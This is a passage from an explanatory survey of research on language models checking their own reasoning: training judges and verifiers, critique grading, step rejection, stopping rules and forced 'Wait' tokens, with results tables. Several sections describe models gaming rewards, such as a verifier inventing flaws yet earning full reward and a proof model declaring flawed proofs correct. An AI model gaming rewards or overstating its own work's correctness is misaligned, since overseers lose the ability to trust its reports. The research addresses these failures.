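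Without balance, a judge can also learn to reject almost every solution. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied training without an answer key, using the model's most common answer to each problem as the label. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PAG on such labels, it collapsed in this way, and its final accuracy fell from around 45% to nearly zero. Their method, which uses equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, avoided the collapse. It also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so balance may not be the only reason. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from catching about 22% of wrong answers to catching nearly 50%, while discarding only about 5% of right ones.

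The model also needs to reason before it gives a verdict. When Pan and colleagues switched off the smaller model's reasoning mode, its checks shrank within 100 training steps from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct", and its verdicts became much less accurate.

### Training only to judge

Chen and colleagues compared training a model only to solve problems with training it only to judge its own solutions. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same mathematics problems and 1,000 training steps for both methods. The table shows the models' accuracy and average response length when solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

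| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy | Trained to judge: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

On average, the models trained to judge answers scored about as well as those trained to solve problems, and they wrote much less. Scores on individual tests sometimes differed widely. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge scored higher on MATH problems (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on the 2025 AIME papers (11.7% against 18.1%).

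Training to solve was less helpful for judging. Chen and colleagues also had each model judge solutions written by a separate 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Model size | Verdict accuracy, original | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts and lowered the accuracy of the middle model's. But the largest model gained 4.4 points from training to solve and 5.0 from training to judge, so at that size the difference between the two kinds of training had almost disappeared.

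Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge answers becomes better at noticing errors as it works, so it checks only when needed. To test this, they took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the 7-billion-parameter models to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the original, while the model trained to solve problems did only marginally better. This supports their explanation, at least for planted mistakes.

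The same results could have other explanations. A model often has to rework a problem to judge a solution, so training it to judge also gives it a lot of practice in solving. The shorter responses may also have a simpler cause than better-timed checks. Judging usually takes fewer tokens than solving, and training on verdicts does not reward longer solutions, whereas training to solve can if longer attempts succeed more often.

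Training to solve may also be a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues do not report the original models' single-attempt accuracy on the six benchmarks, but they do report majority-vote results over 32 solutions for the smallest model. On 500 MATH problems, the original model scored 52.2%, the one trained to solve 54.2%, and the one trained to judge 55.2%. Training to judge matched training to solve here, but neither helped the model solve more than 15 additional problems.

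The advantage of training to judge fell from 1.5 points for the smallest model to 1.0 for the middle one, and the largest model scored 0.5 points lower with this training. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the experiments did not include larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

### Training to solve and judge together

Zhang and colleagues train a model to solve problems and to judge its own solutions in the same run. Each batch mixes new problems with solutions the model wrote during the last 60 training steps. Older solutions drop out, so the model learns to judge the kind of mistakes it makes now.

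One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model both to solve problems and to judge their own answers. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the larger model scored 43.8% with this joint training and 43.0% when trained only to solve. The smaller model gained more, scoring 56.6% with joint training and 52.9% without it. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) describes another joint method, tested on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which improved the accuracy of their verdicts by up to 2.8 times over training only to solve.

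The larger model correctly judged 87.2% of its own solutions to 500 MATH problems. Accepting every solution would have scored 83.6%, because 418 of them were right. Zhang and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of right solutions accepted. Together, the two figures imply that the model accepted 414 of the right solutions but rejected only 22 of the 82 wrong ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4o rejected 24 of the wrong solutions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 33. Because the larger model misses almost three quarters of the errors, its verdicts are of limited use for deciding when to revise.

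It can still help to choose among several solutions. Zhang and colleagues let each solution cast

1 + αs

votes for its answer, where s is the probability the model gives to the verdict "yes, correct" and α sets the influence of that verdict. With 16 solutions per problem, this raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH from 86.0% with an ordinary majority vote to 87.2%. On the 2024 AIME papers, the smaller model rose from 52.0% to 57.7%. For the smaller model, α was only 0.1, which with 16 solutions is too little to overturn even a one-vote lead. Its verdicts could therefore only break ties, which are common on problems where a model gives many different answers.

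Checking a solution took 24% as many tokens as generating one for the larger model and 35% as many for the smaller model. Generating and checking 16 solutions therefore used about as many tokens as generating 20 without checks for the larger model, and 22 for the smaller. The comparison with majority voting did not adjust for these extra tokens. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters did worse than majority voting, perhaps because it had never trained on solutions like these. Its scores tracked correctness less closely on the trained model's solutions than on those from two ordinary instruction-tuned models.

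Chen and colleagues tested joint training too, along with two schedules that train the tasks separately. One trains the model to judge answers for 400 steps and then to solve problems for 600. The other alternates between the two tasks throughout. The table shows average accuracy on their six benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
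| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between solving and judging worked best for all three models, scoring 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to solve. Mixing the two tasks in every step gave no consistent benefit and lowered the largest model's accuracy, in contrast to the results of Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and training problems, so it is hard to tell whether mixing caused the poorer results. Judging also adds computation, which is not reflected when methods are compared by number of steps.

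### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict that a solution is wrong does not locate the error, so the model may repeat the same mistake or abandon a good approach because of an arithmetic error. Rewarding correct verdicts does little to teach the model to find the error, since it can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason and still receive the full reward.

Training a judge on the answer key can also reward it for accepting faulty reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, gives the example of a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. Zhang used a program to recompute the arithmetic and look for inconsistent quantities in a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to school mathematics problems. About 34% of the solutions with right answers failed at least one check. Some of these may have been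 sound, because the program tracked quantities by simple text matching, but about 16% of the solutions with right answers failed the arithmetic check.

One response to this problem is to judge single steps. Researchers have also trained models to write better critiques, either by grading the critiques or by giving the model a better-informed critique as an example.

### Grading the critique

Proofs make the problem more pressing, because many have no final answer to compare with a key. For Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

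1 − |s′ − s|

provided the response has the required format. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if it invents the flaw it describes. For example, it might overlook a real gap in the fourth step, object to a sound second step, and still score the proof correctly.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's critiques, then used those grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade for the critique, so an invented flaw can cancel the reward for a correct score. The average critique grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier also produced the grades used to measure this improvement, so some of the rise may reflect its own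 preferences.

When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment, which has to predict that score and describe the flaws accurately. The table shows the highest reward available in several cases.

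| Proof's score from the verifier | Model's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw. Because the proof's score makes up most of the reward, a model cannot do well by writing bad proofs and criticising them accurately.

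The final model, much larger than those in the other experiments here, wrote and checked its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that self-checking can work on long proofs, but they don't isolate its effect from those of the large search and the rest of the training.

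The method also depended on expert labels at first. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with automatic labelling, in which the model used majority votes to check the flaws reported in repeated critiques. They found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

### Learning from a reference solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains a model to check answers without expert grading. The method works from the fact that errors are easier to find with a correct solution for comparison. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, a faulty attempt and a reference solution. The student sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to write what the teacher would have written.

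Let x be the problem, y the attempt and y* the reference solution. The training minimises

E[D(V(· | x, y), V*(· | x, y, y*))] + λL

where V gives the student's probabilities for a verdict and critique, and V* gives the teacher's. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. L is a reinforcement learning loss that favours correct verdicts, and λ sets its weight.

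The student writes its own critique during training, and the teacher's probabilities show how to continue it at each point. This matters because the student will later have to continue its own text, even when it has started badly. When Wu and Raghunathan instead fine-tuned the student on the teacher's critiques, the resulting verifier brought no gain.

In one of their examples, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The solver took the plain average of the starting terms and answered 1,010. The original model accepted this answer, but the trained verifier rejected it on the grounds that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct answer, 1,347, is higher because the later starting terms are larger and enter more of the averages.

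Wu and Raghunathan tested the method with Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier. When the verifier rejected a solution, the solver revised it using the critique, for up to 20 rounds. The test used about 150 competition problems that the solver rarely got right ("Hard") and about 150 that it failed in all 32 trial attempts ("Hardest"). Final accuracy on the Hardest problems reached 5.5%, which was up to twice the accuracy with an untrained verifier. On the Hard problems it reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. Without verification, Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 2.7% on the Hardest problems and 17.8% on the Hard ones.

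Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less. Wu and Raghunathan also found that critiques helped independently of the verdicts. They supplied perfect verdicts from the answer key and varied only the critique. On the Hard problems, the untrained model's critiques raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution was wrong, and the trained verifier's critiques added another 3.2 points.

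Trained verifiers are still far from reliable. In one published example, the verifier marks an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect, then recalculates it and gets 140 hours again. Wu and Raghunathan also tried rewarding critiques the way Shao and colleagues do, and saw little effect. But they did not have the original meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques instead, so this was not a full test of the method.

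The gains were much larger on science questions. Wu and Raghunathan applied the same method to SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and again divided the problems by difficulty.

| Method | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
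| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0% | 23.6% |

These figures show that the recipe works on science questions when the training data is also science, but not that a verifier trained on mathematics can judge science. The larger models had no such extra training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a verifier can make up for size in general. The problem groups could also favour the larger models more or less than a random sample would, depending on how much their weaknesses overlap with those of Qwen3-8B.

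### Training the solver with the verifier's feedback

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier, which they kept fixed, to improve the solver. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. During further training, the model wrote a solution, received a critique and revised its work, and it was rewarded if the final answer was right.

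The solver's accuracy on first attempts, which it wrote before receiving any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest ones. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain. Critiques may have helped because they sometimes lead to a right answer on a problem where every unaided attempt fails, which provides a training signal where there was none.

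Much of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. The next table combines the Hard and Hardest problems.

| Solver's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own untrained critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's critiques | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Of the 7.5 points the solver gained on first attempts, 6.1 came from practice in responding to its own critiques. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds, when its better critiques had more chances to help.

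Training the verifier requires a reference solution for every problem, although the trained verifier can check new work without one. This restricts the method to problems that someone has already solved, and to fields where a correct solution is useful for comparison. The version with untrained critiques needs only final answers, which it uses to reward the solver.

### When scores rise but accuracy does not

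A model that keeps revising until it approves of its own work can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution 10% of the time, independently in each round. If the solver never fixes the error, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong version within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The revisions may also make an argument more persuasive without fixing the error.

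Wu and Raghunathan observed this pattern with the untrained verifier, whose scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. Anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the solutions were improving.

The problem showed up in measurements of coverage, the share of solutions accepted by a given round, and precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. Both measures are needed because a judge can reach high precision by accepting only a few easy cases. If one judge accepts 50 of 1,000 solutions with 50% precision and another accepts 400 with 30%, it is unclear which is better. Comparing their precision at the same coverage resolves this.

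At equal coverage, the trained verifier was roughly three to five times as precise as the untrained one. Its precision also rose as it accepted more solutions, which means the solutions it accepted later were right more often than the earlier ones. For instance, if precision rises from 20% at 10% coverage to 30% at 20% coverage, 40% of the newly accepted solutions are right. Further rounds with the untrained verifier did not make accepted solutions more reliable.

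Self-assigned scores can also mislead during training. Pan and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts at a problem. Its answers became more uniform, but the majority answer remained right only about 70% of the time. At first, about 95% of the rewards were still correct, because when the majority was wrong, most of the other answers were wrong too and rightly earned nothing. As the answers converged, more attempts matched a wrong majority and were rewarded, and the share of correct rewards fell to about 80%. Discarding problems with little agreement did not help, because the most damaging errors were those the model made consistently. Adding the trained judge kept the share of correct rewards above 90%.

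## Deciding during a solution whether to continue, step back or stop

A model can also use a judgement partway through a problem to decide, after each new step, whether to keep the step and continue, discard it and sample another from the same point, or stop and give its answer. Keeping a bad step can ruin the solution, discarding a good one wastes tokens, and stopping at the wrong moment can produce a wrong answer.

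### Recoverability

One way to decide whether a step is worth keeping is to ask how likely the model is to succeed if it continues from there. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, call this probability recoverability. For a problem q and a partial solution p, they define it as

V(q, p) = Pr[R(q, y) = 1], with y drawn from π(· | q, p)

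where π is the model, y is a random continuation, and R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Before the first step, V is the model's ordinary chance of solving the problem.

Recoverability differs from correctness. A wrong step hardly lowers recoverability if the model would soon fix the mistake, while a correct but unhelpful step can lower it a great deal by leading the model into a dead end.

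Researchers estimate recoverability by restarting the model many times from the same point and counting right answers. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.11. Measuring the damage done by one step means subtracting two such estimates, each with its own error. To detect a difference of δ 80% of the time, the number of continuations needed at each end is roughly

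n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² μ(1 − μ)/δ²

where μ is the typical chance of success. With μ at 0.5, detecting a loss of 0.3 takes about 44 continuations at each end, and detecting a loss of 0.05 takes about 1,600.

Small losses of this kind can add up to failure. In one trace from Qwen3-14B, estimated recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, with an average change of about −0.05 per step. The overall decline was clear, but no single step's loss could be distinguished from sampling noise. Across three models and five mathematics tests, sampling 16 continuations from each of two neighbouring steps was enough to detect only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between them. Subhnil and colleagues had looked for the failing step in traces that a single step had ruined, but some traces may have no such step.

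### Self-Step Rejection

Xiong and colleagues' method, Self-Step Rejection, compares recoverability after each step with a barrier set at 70% of its starting value, rather than measuring each step's loss. In the trace above, the barrier would be 0.7 × 0.891, or about 0.62. Steps that leave recoverability clearly above the barrier are labelled "accept", and the first step that leaves it clearly below is labelled "reject". Later steps get no label, because any low recoverability after them may be due only to the rejected step. Steps that are still too close to the barrier to classify after 16 continuations also get no label.

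These labels are approximate because "clearly" means by more than one standard error, which is a loose standard, and because the rejected step may only complete a decline that earlier steps began.

A model could also match many of the labels by recognising hard problems or late steps, which would not help it choose between two candidates for the same position. Xiong and colleagues therefore sample several candidates from the same partial solution, near the point where recoverability crosses the barrier. When one candidate earns "accept" and another "reject", training adds the loss

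log(1 + exp[−(zₐ − zᵣ)])

where zₐ and zᵣ are the scores the model gives to the accepted and rejected candidates. The loss is 0.13 if the accepted candidate scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Both candidates share the same problem and position, so only the difference between the steps can reduce this loss.

The scores come from a small LoRA module added to the model's own weights. With the module on, the model reads the problem, the partial solution and the candidate step, and the score is the difference between its logits for the tokens "+" and "−". With the module off, the model writes exactly as it did before training, so the training teaches it to judge steps but not to write better ones. A final round of reinforcement learning adjusts the module's decisions by rewarding solutions that end in the right answer.

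To solve a new problem, the model writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens and scores it. If the score is too low, the software deletes the step and samples another from the same point. It allows at most 8 candidates per position and 12 rejections per solution. If all 8 candidates fail, it keeps the best one, and after 12 rejections it keeps every new step. Qwen3-14B took about nine steps per problem, and the software rejected 21% of candidates. The software can discard only the newest step, whereas a model trained with Pyligent can return to any earlier one.

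In one AIME problem about a Sudoku-like grid, the gate rejected a step that set up the remaining count but did not compute it. The next candidate step gave the count, 56, and the model then reached the right answer. The rejected step was unproductive, which is enough to lower recoverability even if nothing in the step is false.

Selective rejection makes sense because bad candidates are uncommon. Xiong and colleagues sampled 27 candidates from one partial solution and found a median recoverability of 0.938, with only two candidates at 0.5 or less.

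### How much of the gain comes from judgement

The table shows accuracy averaged over five sets of competition problems, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 54.5% (1.00) | 25.1% (1.00) | 56.7% (1.00) |
| Random rejection | 54.5% (1.14) | 20.9% (1.26) | 60.3% (1.14) |
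| Resampling low-confidence steps | 58.2% (0.98) | 22.9% (1.04) | 59.3% (1.00) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21) | 30.5% (1.40) | 66.8% (1.28) |
| Voting with early stopping | 63.2% (4.47) | 28.5% (6.23) | 70.1% (4.68) |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 62.4% (8.11) | 30.2% (8.06) | 70.6% (7.34) |

Self-Step Rejection raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points while using 1.21 to 1.40 times the tokens. A majority vote over eight solutions used seven to eight times the tokens. The vote did slightly worse than Self-Step Rejection on two of the models and 3.8 points better on gpt-oss-20b.

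Random rejection, which discards steps without judging them, made no difference on Qwen3-14B and lowered the Llama model's score by 4.2 points, but raised gpt-oss-20b's by 3.6. Resampling alone may therefore account for about a third of the 10.1-point gain on gpt-oss-20b. Using token confidence also gave part of the benefit on two of the models, with almost no extra computation.

Small test sets make these comparisons uncertain. The five sets contain 293 problems, and three have only 30 to 33 each. Because each set has equal weight, one problem in a set of 30 moves the average by 0.67 points, so the 3.6 points could come from five or six problems in the small sets. The random control may be even less precise. Its scores on the two 100-problem sets are all multiples of one thirtieth, such as 86.7% and 23.3%, which suggests that it covered only 30 problems from each.

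Other tests on Qwen3-14B support the design of the training. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5% without the pairs of candidates from the same partial solution, and to 60.0% without the final reinforcement learning. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the barrier as bad, accuracy fell to 57.1% and compute rose to 1.62 times that of a single attempt. With steps of 256 or 512 tokens, the method did no better than a single attempt.

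### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair comparison has to count all the tokens a method generates, including rejected steps, critiques and text written to choose among answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens this way and also converts the cost to dollars, since providers charge different prices for reading and writing text.

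The next step is to compare accuracy at the same cost. If a method has no setting at the chosen cost, one can mix it with a cheaper method. Suppose the cheap method costs C₁ and has accuracy A₁, while the expensive one costs C₂ and has accuracy A₂. Using the expensive method on a random share f of problems gives

cost = C₁ + f(C₂ − C₁)

accuracy = A₁ + f(A₂ − A₁)

On Qwen3-14B, Self-Step Rejection uses 1.21 times the compute of a single attempt, and majority voting over eight solutions uses 8.11 times. With the same total compute as Self-Step Rejection, one could use voting on about 3% of problems (0.21/7.11) and a single attempt on the rest. Voting on every problem adds 7.9 points, so this mixture would raise average accuracy from 54.5% to about 54.7%. The same calculation for voting with early stopping gives 55.0%. Self-Step Rejection reached 64.6%, more than 9 points above either mixture.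 On gpt-oss-20b, voting on every problem scores higher than Self-Step Rejection, but the best mixture at 1.28 times the compute of a single attempt reaches only 57.7%, compared with 66.8% for Self-Step Rejection.

This calculation somewhat understates how well voting could work, because a better scheme would reserve the extra attempts for hard problems. We can also infer little from it about large compute budgets. With the compute needed for eight ordinary solutions, one could generate six with Self-Step Rejection and vote among them, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

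The random control allows a more direct comparison. When Xiong and colleagues lowered the target rejection rate to 12.5%, Self-Step Rejection used 1.14 times as much compute as a single attempt, the same as random rejection. It scored 62.1%, compared with 54.5% for random rejection.

The number of generated tokens does not reflect all the computing time required. Training took about 200 hours per model on a server with H200 graphics processors, which is worthwhile only if the model then solves many problems. Scoring each step also takes time, although the total running time on Qwen3-14B rose only from 1.09 hours to 1.26.

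Yang, Li and colleagues applied their accounting to newer models. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt per problem, at an average cost of 5.1 cents. When it critiqued and revised its answer, it scored 80.0%, solving two more problems, at 9.6 cents. When it wrote three solutions and chose one, it scored 86.7%, at 17.6 cents.

Their programming results show that handling failures well can matter as much as judgement. Averaged over five models, choosing among three programs in this way scored 8.6 points below a single attempt, partly because the model sometimes returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the average to 3.6 points above a single attempt, without extra computation.

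### When another revision is worthwhile

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) decides when to stop by comparing the expected improvement from another round with the resources it uses. A simple version of this rule uses the recovery and harm rates, which were 10% and 5% in the earlier example. If p is the chance that the current answer is right, the model should stop once p reaches 67%, even if revision uses no resources. If a round must raise expected accuracy by at least 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05p must be at least 0.02, and the threshold falls to 53%. This rule looks only one round ahead and depends on a good estimate of p.

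Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR* (Self-Verifying Refinement), trained a model to write a solution, a verdict and a confidence score. The model stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 85%. Otherwise it revises the solution, for up to ten rounds. In ReVISE, the model makes a similar choice using stop and refine tokens.

During training, the model always completes three rounds, so it also sees what happens after a mistaken verdict. Part of its reward is for solving the problem, keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. The reward for each self-check is

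0.5[1 − (c − y)²] + b

where c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The extra term b is −0.8c for accepting a wrong answer, 0.2 for rejecting one, and 0.3c for accepting a right one. Accepting a wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore earns −0.625, while accepting a right one earns 0.765.

Because of the extra term, the model does not always earn the most reward by stating its honest confidence, as it would in Damani and colleagues' method. If the model accepts an answer that has probability p of being right, the self-check reward is highest at a stated confidence of 2.1p − 0.8, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 85% then means the answer has about a 79% chance of being right. This need not harm the stopping rule, which only compares confidence with a threshold.

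Chen, Lin and Wang trained Qwen3.5-2B separately on Countdown, school mathematics and competition mathematics. With adaptive stopping, the trained models averaged 56.3% accuracy across seven tests and used three rounds per problem. Without it, the same models reached at most 45.0%, no matter which round the answer was taken from. On GSM8K, the model found the right answer in at least one of ten rounds for 92.5% of problems, but its answer in round ten was right for only 73.6%. Much of the benefit of stopping therefore came from keeping right answers that later revisions would have made wrong.

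Self-Verifying Refinement also did better than voting when both used a similar number of tokens. It used about 8,600 tokens per problem, including the text the model read. A majority vote over five solutions from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used 8,800 and scored 52.9%. Voting over ten solutions scored 56.4% but used twice as many tokens. The comparison may slightly favour Self-Verifying Refinement, because its 85% confidence threshold was also the best of ten on the same tests.

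The model still stopped early with a wrong answer on 29.9% of all problems, and these cases made up about two thirds of its errors. Both parts of the self-check seem necessary, since accuracy was 52.9% for a version that gave only a verdict and 48.2% for one that gave only its confidence.

### Cutting off weak attempts

When a model makes many attempts at a problem, it can abandon the unpromising ones instead of repairing them. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, do this without any training. They measure the model's confidence at each token as

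C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. This number is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the others then have very low probabilities. With two tokens, it is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99 to 1.

The software averages this measure over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It first lets the model finish 16 traces and records the confidence of the least confident window in each. In the stricter version, it sets a threshold that only about the top tenth of these traces would pass. It cuts off any new trace as soon as the window's confidence falls below the threshold. The software takes a vote among the answers from finished traces, weighted by confidence, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the vote or the model has attempted 512 traces.

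With this method, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 92.5% on the 2024 AIME papers, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote over 512 full traces, and used 78% fewer tokens. On the 2025 papers, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% instead of 97.1% with 85% fewer tokens. Some of this saving came from ending the sampling early.

Token uncertainty may work better here than in the experiments by Goel and colleagues because the task is easier. Fu and colleagues average it over thousands of tokens and compare attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison. The method still fails when the model is confident and wrong. On another competition, the stricter version lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.8% to 92.0%.

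The reductions are also large partly because the baseline uses so many tokens. Even after an 85% cut, gpt-oss-120b used about as many tokens per problem as 78 full traces. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses confidence to decide whether to stop or revise, reports using 62 to 286 times fewer tokens than a vote among 512 answers. A comparison with a much smaller vote would be more informative.

### Forcing a model to keep thinking

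The opposite approach is to prevent a model from stopping. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the end token and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" was added, it reread the question and counted three.

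Accuracy on the 2024 AIME papers rose from 50.0% to 56.7% (from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems). It levelled off after about six interruptions, and too many could send the model into a loop. With two interruptions, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word all gave 50.0%. That difference is one problem, so it is weak evidence that the word matters.

Later studies found that the method was unreliable. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in such experiments comes from comparing normal traces with ones that were cut short. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3%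 at about 16,000 tokens. Dividing the same number of tokens among separate attempts and taking a majority vote worked better. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, forced thinking lowered the accuracy of two models and raised that of gpt-oss-20b by 2.8 points.

### Why models keep rechecking settled answers

Reasoning models often recheck too much without any prompting. Cheng and colleagues, for example, saw models propose the same answer repeatedly. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, trace some of this rechecking to an early guess. They had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer given after reasoning. On three tests, reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses and the final answer differed most.

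Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces, so Dang and colleagues also ran an intervention. They let a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reach its first answer, then deleted the question from its input and let it continue. On the 2024 AIME papers, the first answer came after about 5,000 tokens on average. The model normally wrote another 5,800 tokens after that, but wrote 2,700 without the question. Across five datasets, the text after the first answer shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on the two letter-counting datasets and rose on the other three. The largest rise, on the 2025 AIME papers, was three problems out of 30.

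Deleting the question could also shorten a trace by preventing the model from checking whether it misread the problem. In a more direct test of the guesses, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements containing wrong answers to particular letter-counting questions. When it later solved those questions, its traces averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong statements about other questions. For a different set of questions, training on the correct answers shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412. Early guesses therefore seem to cause some of the rechecking, at least on this simple task. Several existing methods for shortening traces left much of the effect in place.

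A model can learn to stop earlier without losing much accuracy. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, interrupted finished traces at up to 40 points and asked the model for its answer at each. In one trace, the answer was right after 1,235 tokens, changed to a wrong one, then became right again after 1,573 and stayed right. They trained the model to continue reasoning until the point where its answer no longer changed, and to stop from then on. A penalty kept the rest of its writing close to the original.

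The labels do not depend on whether the answer is right, because stopping early does not lower accuracy if the model would have kept a wrong answer to the end. With this training, Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens on MATH problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy and used slightly more tokens on average than the trained model. A fixed limit cuts the model off on hard problems before it has an answer, whereas the trained model can spend longer on them.

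## Checking whether second thoughts change the answer

A model that keeps rechecking its work can look careful without becoming more accurate. To test whether rechecking has any effect, researchers have tracked whether a model's answer changes during its reasoning trace, removed or altered its reflections, and inserted errors to see whether it corrects them.

### Why counting "wait" is not enough

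DeepSeek's researchers tracked reflection by counting words such as "wait" and "mistake", but these counts depend heavily on a model's style. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed errors in models' solutions to school mathematics problems and recorded the first word each model wrote next. QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 73% of the time. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 began most often with "But", at only 27%, yet it reached the right answer in about 91% of cases, averaged over Tsui's three tests.

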